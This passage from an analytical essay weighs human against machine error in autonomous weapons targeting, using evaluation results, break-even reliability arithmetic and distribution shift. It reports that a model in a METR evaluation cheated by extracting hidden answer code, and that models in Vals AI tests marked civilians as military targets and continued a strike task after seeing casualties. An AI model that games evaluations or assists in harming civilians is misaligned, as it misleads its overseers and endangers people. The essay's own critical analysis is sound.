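| Police officers | High anxiety; suspects were armed or surrendering | Wrong decisions almost doubled, to nearly 20 percent |
| Norwegian military cadets | Extreme lack of sleep | 59 percent would obey an order to shoot people not positively identified as combatants |

The table does not provide a human error rate for combat. The first three results are about misses, and the last is about obedience. Heller defends using shooting accuracy, arguing that a soldier who picks the right target can still hit a civilian nearby. That is true, but it means some of the gain from replacing soldiers would come from better aim, which a weapon can have without choosing its own targets.

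Marta Bo, one of the critics Heller was answering, objected that nobody can compare human and machine errors in targeting without statistics on the human ones. Heller called this a legitimate concern but answered that psychological studies still indicate how likely soldiers are to make mistakes. Those studies show that the error rate is well above zero and rises under pressure, but not whether it is 2 percent or 20 percent for an air-defence crew with ten seconds to decide. A machine with a 5 percent error rate would be less accurate than the crew in the first case and more accurate in the second.

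A list of disasters also leaves out the occasions when a person corrected a machine. Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?* describes the most famous one. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had no better sensor than the system did, but he reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds or thousands of missiles, so he refused to report the alert as a confirmed attack. The system had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for launches.

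Some of the evidence on human failings concerns misconduct. Arkin cites a US Army survey of troops in Iraq, published in 2006, in which about 10 percent admitted mistreating civilians or unnecessarily damaging their property, and 17 percent agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. A machine that cannot feel anger might not commit such abuses, but that would not make it any better at telling a civilian from an insurgent.

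### Whether human error is fixed

Heller makes a good case that training will not reduce these errors by much. Research has found that warning people about biases does not consistently help, and that urging them to take more care has no appreciable effect. Training in statistical reasoning has had some success, but mostly in simple tasks. The US Army examined techniques that improve judgement by slowing it down, such as asking soldiers to consider the opposite of what they are about to decide, and concluded that soldiers in combat may not have time for them.

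However, better equipment can also reduce human error. If AI can improve a machine's recognition of aircraft, it can also warn a human crew that the aircraft on its screen matches a scheduled flight. A future weapon should therefore be compared with a future crew that has such help, which may make far fewer mistakes than the officers in the 1993 experiment.

Heller doubts that this combination works well. People tend to trust automated systems too much, especially when they are busy, and they check less as the system becomes more reliable. Warning them that the system can fail may make them ignore it when it is right, as happened on the *Vincennes*. Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic, who disagree with Heller about almost everything else, share part of this worry. Their 2025 paper, *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, cites an account of US operators who could approve as many as 80 targets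 in an hour, or one every 45 seconds. Heller sees such difficulties as a reason to certify the weapon beforehand instead of relying on human control during an attack, while Schwarz and Renic think they show how machines change the role of the people who work with them.

Whether a crew with AI does better than either alone probably depends on how much time the crew has. If the machine can present its evidence and the crew has a minute to check it against other sources, the crew could catch errors that the machine would repeat. If the crew has three seconds, its approval may do little more than delay the response. The first premise is therefore most convincing for the fastest engagements.

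### How much machines have improved

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) reports tests of how useful the company's models could be to people who misuse them for surveillance and weapons development. In one test, models had to work out where 6,000 social-media photographs had been taken, without search tools or location data. The best model, Mythos Preview, had a median error of 37.0 km.

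Anthropic had no human results for these photographs, so it used figures from GeoGuessr, an online game in which players guess the location of a street scene. In 458 matches, players in the top division (the best 0.01 percent) had a median error of 151 km. The median was 174 km in the next division and 1,714 km in a mid-level one. The players had an advantage because they could look around and move within the scene, while the models saw one still picture. But the images also differed, and a photograph of a famous building may be easier to place than one of an ordinary road. Anthropic concluded that the best models were "approaching superhuman capabilities" at this task. The gap between the models and the players is large enough to make that plausible, but confirming it would require testing both on the same photographs.

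Nobody had tried to mislead Mythos Preview, and it was not choosing a target. Its accuracy was far below what a weapon would need, with only 23.7 percent of the photographs placed within one kilometre of where they were taken. Anthropic noted that the test does not resemble locating a position on a battlefield in near-real time. The test does show that a machine can beat experts at drawing conclusions from scattered visual clues, a skill many people would have called a human strength.

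Opus 5, the Anthropic model that did best in the company's simulated drone tests, had a median error of 181 km on the photographs, worse than the human champions. Progress at one task may be weak evidence of progress at another, even for models from the same company.

Another of Anthropic's tests measured speed. The company invented people in protest movements in Mexico City and Kolkata and generated posts for them across several social-media platforms. The models had to work out which accounts belonged to the same person and whether each person would interest an investigator. A human analyst would need about 2.5 hours just to read a typical sample of about 37,000 words. Mythos Preview delivered its complete assessment in about 11 minutes on average.

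No human analysts did the same task, so the result doesn't show whether people or machines would have been more accurate. The material was artificial, with repetitive and unnatural phrasing, though some of the invented people took more care to hide their links and the harder samples contained more noise. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, roughly matched the best models on easy and medium samples but fell behind on the hard ones. Getting an answer in eleven minutes would transform the work of an intelligence office, but it would be too slow to help the air-defence crew.

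In a third test, the models estimated where 1,697 Twitter users lived from a week of each user's posts. The best median error was 20.1 km, compared with 727 km for always guessing New York City. Again, there was no human baseline. At least one of the six models placed 135 of the users within a kilometre of their homes, but 95 of those had mentioned details such as a street or a college hall. Anthropic attributed another 23 mostly to luck. People who expect to be attacked would presumably be more careful about what they write.

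None of these tests covers the small image-recognition programs that a weapon would carry. For those, Heller relied in 2023 on two commercial products. A system from Malong Technologies, a Chinese company, sorted photographs of consumer goods into a thousand categories with 94.78 percent accuracy, about the same as people. Heller took this as evidence that machines could recognise uniforms. PatScan, a security product, could reportedly recognise certain types of weapon with nearly 95 percent certainty, which Heller took as evidence that machines could tell real guns from toys.

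Schwarz and Renic traced the first figure to company material and the second to a promotional video for a product designed to find concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls and hotels. Neither system had faced smoke, rubble or an enemy in camouflage. Schwarz and Renic add that computer vision still has trouble recognising human actions, particularly violent ones, partly because suitable training data is scarce. They accept that better data and hardware will probably solve some of these problems, but perhaps not others. They call the belief that machines will one day morally outperform soldiers "an article of faith".

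Heller answered that people have the same problems. No army can train a soldier for every situation either, and good results in exercises do not guarantee good results in battle. Machines can train on more situations because they don't need to eat, sleep or visit their families. A realistic exercise for soldiers would also have to reproduce the fear of death, which a machine does not feel. He concluded that armies are much more likely to find ways to improve their weapons than ways to improve their soldiers.

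This is a fair reply to anyone who holds machines to a standard that soldiers do not meet. War frightens soldiers in a way that exercises don't, and a machine feels no fear. But exposure to more situations helps a machine only if they resemble the ones it will later face, and a soldier on an unfamiliar street can draw on a lifetime of knowledge about how children, shopkeepers and frightened people behave. Heller has good reason to expect machines to improve, but Schwarz and Renic are right that expecting improvement is different from having measured a machine that identifies targets in combat better than soldiers do.

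### Whether the progress carries over to combat

Heller uses a legal argument to extend the results of product tests to war. Heller argues that whether someone is a legitimate target usually depends in law on visible signs. This is a reply to critics, who often say that a machine cannot tell who is a legitimate target because it cannot read people's intentions. Soldiers in uniform are lawful targets whatever they intend to do. A soldier surrenders by laying down his weapon and raising his hands, an aircrew by waggling the wings, and a ship by ceasing fire and lowering its flag. If identifying a target mostly means recognising objects and gestures, then progress in recognising them should carry over to war.

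This works best for wars between regular armies. A civilian who takes part in the fighting may be attacked for as long as he does so, but it can be much harder to tell from a distance whether he is delivering ammunition or groceries. Heller thinks that many such cases still depend on visible acts, but he accepts that some need human judgement. He also points out that fighters have disguised themselves as civilians for centuries because it deceives human soldiers. That is a good reason not to assume that people are reliable in these cases, but it isn't evidence that machines would do better.

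Ramos opposes letting machines make the decision to kill, but he mostly agrees with Heller about where they have the best chance of working. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace, where there is little clutter. He thinks they cannot replace human judgement in close combat on the ground, because soldiers there have to work out intentions from context. He does not expect more data or computing power to change this, whereas Heller leaves that question open.

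Automated defences have operated in such places for decades. Arkin's examples include the Patriot air-defence missile and the Phalanx gun. Missile designers try to defeat these weapons, but the gun's task is narrow. A missile approaching a ship at high speed looks unlike most other objects, and a delay can lead to the loss of the ship. People choose the class of target in advance, and the machine picks the individual target from that class.

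Hammes also cites weapons that detect and attack targets on their own. By 1979, the US Navy had fielded the Captor mine, which releases a torpedo when its sensors detect a designated type of target. More than ten countries operate the Harpy, an Israeli drone that flies to a chosen area and searches for a class of targets by their electromagnetic emissions. Hammes also argues that smart sea mines, which try to tell combatants from noncombatants, are probably less likely to hurt noncombatants than older mines that explode on contact. The comparison is sensible and he may well be right, but the older mines are a low standard because they don't try to identify anything. Long service shows that armed forces find self-targeting weapons useful, but it doesn't show how often those weapons attack the wrong target.

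Arkin and Scharre have both pointed to self-driving cars as a sign of what machines may achieve. Even an excellent safety record on the road would be limited evidence about weapons. Other drivers and pedestrians generally want the car to recognise them, and a company can collect data repeatedly on the same streets before it removes the driver. The car also doesn't have to choose targets. Drone races and mock dogfights are closer to combat in one respect, because they test fast control against a skilled human. But the rules still specify in advance which gate the drone must fly through or which aircraft is the opponent.

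According to Anthropic, Ukraine now uses small attack drones that an operator steers through an onboard camera. Once the operator locks on to a target, software flies the last few hundred metres. This resists jamming and helps when the target is moving too fast for a person to follow. Russian forces are trying hard to defeat these drones, so a high hit rate would be strong evidence that the software can steer under combat conditions. But because the operator has already identified the target, even a perfect hit rate would not show whether software could choose one.

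Some drones now appear to choose their own targets. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reported that AI-guided drones in Ukraine could increasingly do so when jamming prevented human control. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* describes a report of 10 June 2026 that Ukrainian forces had used ten "Terminator" drones this way. The Ukrainian developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy said the drones lost their communications link and then used onboard AI to find and attack targets, reportedly killing Russian soldiers. This is much closer to the capability in dispute, because no person picked the individual targets and the enemy was fighting back. However, it is a drone developer's claim about ten drones. Comparing them with human pilots would require knowing how many hit a legitimate target, how many hit nothing, and what else was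 in the area.

American commanders have made broader claims about AI in the 2026 war with Iran. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said AI tools let commanders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react", Arab News reported. He said processes that had taken hours or days now took seconds, although humans would always decide what to shoot. Cooper gave no measure of whether the decisions were smarter. During the same war, a US strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed at least 168 people, most of them children. The United States has not disclosed whether AI played any part in the strike, so it is not evidence for or against the technology.

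The best-documented attack by an apparently autonomous drone went wrong. On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, and one killed three civilians, Tetiana Bubynets, Oleksiy Svirin and Roman Karpiy, as they ran for shelter. The drone had an Nvidia chip and cameras but apparently no antenna for contact with an operator, so Ukrainian air-defence commanders concluded that it had guided itself. Moffett (2026) writes in *Faster, not wiser* that its makers had trained it to find fuel canisters, which stood near a petrol station, and that it miscalculated its flight path and exploded close to the three people.

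On that account, the drone may have recognised the kind of object it was seeking and then missed it. The people who deployed it had already made a worse mistake by instructing it to treat every fuel canister as a military target, which Moffett argues was probably a war crime. A more accurate drone would have carried out that instruction more reliably.

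## Why high average accuracy is not enough

Even if a machine came to identify targets correctly more often than soldiers do, its user would still need to know whether it decides consistently, how well it works in bad conditions, whether it gives any warning of its mistakes, and how much damage those mistakes do. Two weapons with the same average accuracy can differ in all these respects, so a commander might sensibly use one and refuse the other.

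### The components of reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, divide reliability into four components, drawing on industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Consistency means behaving the same way when the same task is repeated. Robustness means continuing to work well when conditions get worse. Predictability means the system can detect when it is likely to fail. The fourth component, which they call safety, means limiting how severe the failures are.

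Rabanser and colleagues measured these components in AI agents, language models that use tools such as web browsers and databases. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that call for web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. The τ-bench tasks put the agent in airline customer service, where it can issue refunds or change bookings. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the remaining 26. Each agent attempted every task five times. The team also reworded the instructions, changed data formats, made tools fail at random and asked each agent how confident it was in its work.

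The consistency score for each task was (2s − 1)², where s is the share of attempts that succeeded. An agent that succeeds five times out of five scores 1, four times scores 0.36, and three times scores 0.04. An agent that fails all five times also scores 1, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy. All the models had low consistency. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because a large model has more ways of attempting a task.

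Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily on both τ-bench and GAIA. The overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, rose moderately on τ-bench and barely rose on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's airline tasks are more structured and so leave an agent fewer ways to go wrong. Most models handled broken tools and altered formats well, but rewording an instruction still made some of them fail.

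Recent models had become more predictable in that they were much better calibrated, but their discrimination had hardly improved on GAIA. A model is well calibrated if its reported confidence matches its success rate, so that it is right 80 percent of the time when it reports 80 percent confidence. Discrimination means being more confident in right answers than in wrong ones. A model that reports 93 percent confidence in every answer, and is right 93 percent of the time, is perfectly calibrated, but its user can't tell from those figures which answers to check. Discrimination probably matters more than calibration in a weapon, because it would let the machine hold its fire in doubtful cases.

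The newest models also broke fewer rules, and most violations were minor. The researchers multiplied the probability of a violation by its average severity, but left the result out of the overall score. They reasoned that an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1 percent.

This is only indirect evidence about weapons, because the agents were language models doing office work and nobody was trying to deceive them. A small image-recognition program usually gives the same answer to the same image, so it may be more consistent than these agents. But the study shows that accuracy can improve quickly while other parts of reliability lag behind.

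Rabanser and colleagues argue that two equally accurate systems can fail in very different ways. One may fail on a fixed set of tasks that its user can learn to avoid, while another fails on different tasks each time. A defender of autonomous weapons could answer that a sufficiently capable machine will be reliable anyway, but Rabanser and colleagues accept this only for a machine that is always right, since it would also be perfectly consistent.

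### Success half the time and four times in five

Data from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, support the defender's answer. METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by the time a skilled person needs for the task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5, released in August 2025, a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50 percent success rate. At 80 percent, the horizon was only 25 minutes, according to METR figures reported in *tdko's Shortform* (2025) on the forum LessWrong.

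In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, with a 50 percent horizon of at least 16 hours. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* put its 80 percent horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes. For both models, the 50 percent horizon was about five times as long as the 80 percent horizon, and both horizons had grown about sevenfold in nine months. The comparison is rough because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, but there is no sign here that the 80 percent horizon was falling further behind.

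METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), attributed the longer horizons mainly to greater reliability and better recovery from mistakes. Arithmetic shows why this is plausible. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time, and cannot correct its errors, has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps. At 99.5 percent, it has an even chance of finishing one of 138 steps. Rabanser and colleagues designed their scores to separate reliability from accuracy, whereas the METR paper counts fewer mistakes as greater reliability, so their findings do not conflict with METR's.

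A weapon would usually need a success rate well above 80 percent. METR does not publish a 99 percent horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks and a few faulty tasks could distort the result, but it expects the trend at that level to be similar. If the curve through GPT-5's 50 and 80 percent horizons continued that far, the model would reach 99 percent only on tasks that take a person about half a minute. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says that horizons have doubled every four months. At that pace, models would go from 50 percent success on a set of tasks to 80 percent in about ten months, and to 99 percent in nearly three years.

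The trend may not hold outside METR's tasks, which are mostly software problems that a computer can mark. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam points out that the 80 percent horizon on OpenAI's own research work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. The models did worse where the tasks required judgement, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, Newsroom America reported.

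Measurement has also become harder. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated so often that its horizon depended heavily on how METR scored the cheating attempts. For example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

### Break-even reliability

How reliable a weapon needs to be depends on what its successes and failures are worth. Let r be the number of engagements per hour, p the share that are correct, G the gain to the user from a correct engagement and L the loss from a wrong one. Then:

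value per hour = r[pG − (1 − p)L]

The value is zero when pG equals (1 − p)L, which gives the break-even reliability:

p = L/(G + L)

Below this share of correct engagements, each further engagement does the user more harm than good. If L is 19 times G, break-even is 19/20, or 95 percent. With a weapon that is right 97 percent of the time, the user gains 0.97G and loses 0.03 × 19G per engagement on average, for a net value of +0.40G. At 93 percent, the net value is −0.40G. At ten engagements an hour, the user gains 4G an hour with the more accurate weapon and loses 4G with the less accurate one. Doubling the speed doubles both the gain and the loss to 8G. Speed is therefore an advantage only above break-even, and a difference of four percentage points in accuracy can decide whether a fast weapon benefits its user.

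The gain G includes the damage that the engagement prevents. For a ship about to be hit by a missile, a correct shot may save the whole crew, while a wrong one may only waste ammunition. Even if L is as large as G, break-even is 50 percent, so a fairly inaccurate gun is worth switching on. Over a city, the gain from destroying one enemy drone may be small compared with the loss from shooting down an airliner. If L is 999 times G, break-even is 99.9 percent. A machine with the same accuracy in both places can therefore be worth using in one and harmful in the other. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* makes the related point that nobody should call a system reliable without saying for which task and for which users.

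Rare disasters make L easy to underestimate. If 99 of every 100 wrong engagements each waste a missile, a loss of G, and the other hits an airliner, a loss of 1,801G, then the average loss is 19G. A user who has seen only the smaller losses would estimate L as G and conclude that a weapon with 93 percent accuracy was far above break-even, when it was below.

Predictability can make such a weapon worth using. Suppose it averages 93 percent because, in every 100 targets, it is right on 99 percent of the 80 clear ones and 69 percent of the 20 doubtful ones. If L is 19G, attacking all 100 produces a net loss of 40G. If the weapon can recognise the doubtful targets and leave them alone, attacking the other 80 produces a net gain of 64G, even though the weapon is no better at identifying targets.

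Commanders can get some of the same benefit by limiting a weapon to tasks it does well. To do this, they need separate results for each task, because success rates can vary widely. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), for example, coding agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

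Faster decisions can also lead a user to accept more errors. When each second of delay carries a fixed penalty, as in the earlier calculation with Wald's test, a crew with a better system uses part of the time saved to reduce its error rate. But if another aircraft is always waiting for a decision and L is 19G, the value per hour is highest at an error rate of about 1 percent for both systems. The weaker system then decides about 400 cases an hour and the better one about 1,600. The better system is worth four times as much to its user, who has no reason to slow it down, but it also makes four times as many mistakes per hour. If reloading limited the rate of fire, the crew would gain less from deciding faster and would do better to use the extra time to improve accuracy.

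### The number of strikes

The US air campaign against Iran in 2026 shows how large the number of engagements can become. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, or about one every four minutes. Planners used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications to help commanders identify targets, rank them and choose weapons. This was not a campaign by autonomous weapons, since officers were supposed to review every target. But more engagements mean more errors, whoever approves them.

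The White House said that all the targets were legitimate, which is hard to reconcile with the strike on the school in Minab. Nobody has published a reliable error rate for the campaign, so the rates here are invented for illustration. An error rate of 1 percent across the 13,000 strikes would mean 130 wrong strikes. If better AI halved that rate but tripled the number of strikes, 195 of the 39,000 strikes would be wrong. To keep the number of wrong strikes from rising, the error rate has to fall by at least the same factor as the number of strikes grows.

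Faster targeting does not always mean more strikes. If an air force has a fixed list of 13,000 targets and AI only lets it finish the list sooner, halving the error rate cuts the number of wrong strikes from 130 to 65. But the list may not stay fixed. According to Klare, Maven can review damage reports after an attack and produce new target lists within minutes, and American officials valued this speed because it kept Iranian forces from rebuilding.

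Break-even reliability would not show the user the extra errors. With L at 19G, the campaign with 13,000 strikes is worth 10,400G to the attacker, and the larger, more accurate campaign is worth 35,100G. The attacker gains more than three times as much from the larger campaign, but people living near the targets suffer 50% more wrong strikes. A military that gave more weight to their deaths would use a higher L, but the formula would still include only the gains and losses that the attacker chose to count.

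### Shared failure

An error rate also does not show whether mistakes happen one at a time or all together. Suppose a mission uses 100 identical drones, each of which attacks the wrong target 2 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, about two drones attack the wrong target per mission, and eight or more do so in only about one mission in a thousand. If the drones share a flaw that a particular condition triggers, all 100 may attack the right target in 49 missions and the wrong one in the fiftieth, which is the same 2 percent error rate.

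Most real swarms would fall between these extremes. For n drones with error rate e, where every pair has the same correlation ρ between their errors, the spread in the number of errors is:

variance = n × e(1 − e) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With 100 drones and a 2 percent error rate, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is 1.4 errors when the correlation ρ is 0 and 14 when ρ is 1. Even a correlation of 0.1 raises the standard deviation to 4.6. Small correlations matter in a large swarm because it has so many pairs of drones.

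The difference matters to the user because harm often grows faster than the number of errors. An army can usually absorb two stray attacks, but 100 simultaneous attacks on its own troops could lose a battle, and 100 on a neutral country's forces could start a war. Majority votes do not correct shared mistakes, as in the eye-chart experiment. If three drones that each err 2 percent of the time vote on each target, the majority is wrong about 0.12 percent of the time when their errors are independent, but still 2 percent of the time when they all make the same mistakes.

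Results from language models suggest that repeated attempts are neither independent nor identical. METR reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running more copies of the model would help with the tasks with mixed results, but not with those it always failed. Drones in a swarm see a target from different angles, which should make their errors less alike, but they would still share their training.

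People can fail together too. Every member of Ramos's platoon who reported to him made the same mistake, and the naval officers in the 1993 experiment shared biases. Still, soldiers differ in experience and temperament, so one may object, as Petrov did in 1983. A software update can also spread a new fault to thousands of weapons overnight, which is hard to do with soldiers. But once engineers find a shared fault, one update can remove it from every weapon, whereas an army has to retrain its soldiers one by one. Shared failure is therefore most dangerous the first time it happens, and a side that launches its whole arsenal at once has no chance to learn from a first mission.

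### Whether beating the average human is enough

Many defenders of autonomous weapons would accept all this and reply that soldiers fail too. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) argues that states would be obliged to use autonomous weapons if they followed the laws of war as well as weapons with a human in the loop, such as remotely piloted drones, do on average. Part of its reasoning is that fewer soldiers would bear the psychological and moral burden of killing.

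A machine can be more accurate than soldiers and still not be accurate enough to use. If soldiers are right 90 percent of the time, a machine is right 93 percent of the time, and the accuracy needed to justify firing (break-even reliability) is 95 percent, neither should fire. Requiring the machine to be more accurate than people can also be too strict. When a missile will arrive before any person can react, the only alternative to the machine is no defence, so a machine less accurate than an unhurried officer may be well worth having.

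Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, defend autonomous weapons in principle but offer a more careful standard, drawn from civil engineering. A bridge does not have to withstand every possible flood, because making it that strong would waste resources better used elsewhere. It has to meet a degree of reliability that they call its tolerance level. This level depends on the cost of building the bridge, its value, the harm its failure would cause, and who would suffer that harm. An autonomous weapon might likewise be permissible even if it sometimes killed civilians by mistake.

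Simpson and Müller respond to the objection that enemy civilians never agreed to this risk and gain nothing from it. They compare these civilians to villagers in a valley that floods. A dam exposes the villagers to the new danger that it will collapse, but they still benefit if they are less likely to drown than before. Likewise, enemy civilians benefit if an army with autonomous weapons is less dangerous to them than an army of people alone.

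They derive from this two requirements that a weapon must meet. The risk to civilians must be lower than the risk from an all-human force, and it must be as low as is technically feasible. The first requirement resembles the average-human standard, but it concerns the risk from military operations as a whole rather than the error rate per strike. In the invented example from Iran, the campaign with half the error rate and three times the strikes would fail this requirement, because civilians would face 195 wrong strikes instead of 130.

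This requirement rests on Simpson and Müller's moral assumption that an army must not put enemy civilians in more danger to protect its own soldiers. They acknowledge that some philosophers disagree, and that on the opposing view a state could sometimes use autonomous weapons that increased the risk to civilians.

Simpson and Müller also discuss a case in which a policy with a lower average risk is unjust. In it, 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so about 40 will die. One policy halves everyone's risk, which leaves 20 expected deaths. Another nearly eliminates the risk for 19 million people but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the other million, which leaves 11. The second policy saves more lives, but it makes a million people less safe for the benefit of the rest, and they reject that kind of trade.

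Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons can avoid the problem, because civilians as a group would be safer and only the attacker's soldiers would gain more. But a systematic error could bring the problem back. In their example, robots hunt for pickup trucks with heavy guns mounted on the back. If such a robot mistook trucks carrying drilling pipe for gun trucks, it might reduce civilian deaths overall while making life much more dangerous for well-drillers. By Simpson and Müller's reasoning, a lower average risk to civilians would not justify that.

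They still expect some weapons to pass, particularly in the air, under water, in space and in almost uninhabited areas. They favour regulation over a ban. Regulators would have to judge a weapon by its record over many uses, much as drug regulators judge a drug by how often it causes side effects, although the true error rate is hard to measure.

Their second requirement also bears on the speed-accuracy trade-off, which they do not discuss. If waiting a few more seconds would make a weapon less likely to kill a civilian, and the attacker can wait, then firing at once creates a technically avoidable risk, even if the machine is already more accurate than any soldier.

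## Failures in conditions the system was not trained on

A program that finds tanks correctly in 98 percent of summer trials may do far worse in snow. The cause is distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train or test a system and the data it receives in use.

Even a small share of unfamiliar targets can bring a weapon's average accuracy below the break-even level. If the program is right about 98 percent of familiar targets but only 25 percent of unfamiliar ones, and break-even reliability is 95 percent, the weapon falls below break-even once about 4 percent of its targets are unfamiliar. Perfect accuracy on familiar targets would raise that limit only to just under 7 percent, so improvement on familiar targets cannot keep a weapon above break-even if it often meets unfamiliar ones.

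### How a classifier learns and why it fails

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. Engineers give it thousands of labelled images, and training adjusts its internal numbers so that the correct labels get higher scores. Training includes no definition of a tank, so it gives weight to whatever separates the tank pictures from the others, which may be the gun barrel or the mud behind the vehicle.

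Take an invented classifier with two categories, tank and truck, and two clues. A visible gun barrel adds 2 to its total, and the lack of one subtracts 2. Track marks on the ground add 3, and a lack of them subtracts 3, because in the training pictures, all from one summer, the tanks had churned up muddy fields while the trucks had kept to the roads. A positive total means "tank" and a negative one means "truck". Many classifiers turn such a total, s, into a confidence with this formula:

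confidence = 1/(1 + e^(−|s|))

The program then gives these answers:

| What the camera sees | Barrel | Tracks | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank in a muddy field, from the side | +2 | +3 | +5 | Tank, 99.3% |
| Truck on a road | −2 | −3 | −5 | Truck, 99.3% |
| Tank on frozen ground, from the side | +2 | −3 | −1 | Truck, 73% |
| Tank on frozen ground, from the front | −2 | −3 | −5 | Truck, 99.3% |
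| Tractor with a raised loader in a muddy field | +2 | +3 | +5 | Tank, 99.3% |

Winter removes the track marks. A new camera angle hides the barrel, because a gun pointed at the camera looks like a small circle instead of a long tube. The tractor is a type of vehicle that was not in the training data, and its loader resembles a barrel.

The program gives the tractor as high a confidence score as it gives a real tank. The score depends on how far the total lies from the boundary between the two categories, not on how closely the picture resembles the training pictures. The program also has to divide 100 percent between "tank" and "truck", even when the right answer is neither. Engineers can adjust the scores to match the success rate on a set of test pictures, but the scores may no longer match when the pictures change.

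Repeated looks from the same angle give the same misleading clues, so in unfamiliar conditions there can be a level of error that more looks won't reduce. Extra time helps more if it brings a different view. If a drone circled the tank on frozen ground, its camera would capture the barrel, and the program's confidence that the tank was a truck would fall from 99.3 to 73 percent, though the program would still label it a truck.

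*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses the term covariate shift for a change in the distribution of inputs, p(x), while the probability of each label for a given input, p(y|x), stays the same. For example, a tank in the snow may look different from the tanks in the training data, but the correct label is still "tank". The paper's example is a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. The cause can also lie in the machine, such as a camera that starts to blur, a worn mounting that vibrates, or software designed for Celsius that receives Fahrenheit.

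In other cases p(y|x) changes, so the same image has a different correct answer. An army may move out of a barracks and a school may move in without any change to the roof. A ceasefire changes the status of every enemy tank without changing how the tanks look. Winter pictures would help the tank classifier, but more pictures of the barracks roof would not show that the building is now a school. The system would need other evidence, such as a playground, a school website or a report from someone who knows the town.

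### The US Air Force's missile detector

In 2021, Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported the best-known military example of changed appearance, an experimental target-recognition program described by Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer. The program had learned from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle, but the new test required it to find several missiles from almost directly overhead, according to HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting*. Simpson, whom Military Times later quoted, said the program "was confidently wrong," since it appeared to be right 90 percent of the time but was actually right about 25 percent of the time.

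The false confidence would have mattered more to a commander than the low accuracy. If the loss from a wrong engagement (L) equals the gain from a correct one (G), a commander who believed the 90 percent figure would expect to gain an average of 0.8G per engagement. At the actual accuracy of 25 percent, he would lose an average of 0.5G. If the program had reported 25 percent confidence, he would have had reason not to use it.

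This was one officer's account of an experiment. It does not give the number of images or make clear whether 25 percent is the share of missiles that the program found or the share of its detections that were correct. The angle and the number of missiles also changed together, so the account does not show which change reduced performance more.

Object detectors have since become both faster and more accurate, and general-purpose models learn from far more varied images than a program trained on one missile seen from one angle. The 25 percent figure is therefore a poor estimate of what a current system would achieve. But the weakness remains. In the eye-chart experiment, just turning the letters the other way made Claude's default mode fail.

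### Commercial models and military images

*Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (Vals AI, November 2026) tested current general-purpose models on military images. Vals AI, a San Francisco company that evaluates AI models, built a three-dimensional computer scene of a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine, with trenches, villages, armoured vehicles, soldiers, civilians, journalists and medics. Its researchers saved images from almost 200 camera views, as attack and observer drones would see them, and asked models to mark military targets. The models often marked civilians, ambulances and soldiers who were surrendering or incapacitated.

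In a second test, the models reported whether people were visible in images from an observer drone. A simulated strike followed each positive report, and the model then saw an image of the casualties. Most models continued the task. A model that reports a person on the ground has read the image correctly, so this test measured willingness to take part more than recognition skill.

The third test used real satellite images, some from as recently as 2025, of the area around Minab in southern Iran, where a US strike in February 2026 hit a girls' school next to an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps base. The researchers asked each model 32 times to pick out military objectives. NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school as one in 22 trials (69 percent), more often than any other model, while OpenAI's models never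 did. The study covered models from eight companies, and those from Google, xAI and DeepSeek also sometimes marked civilian objects.

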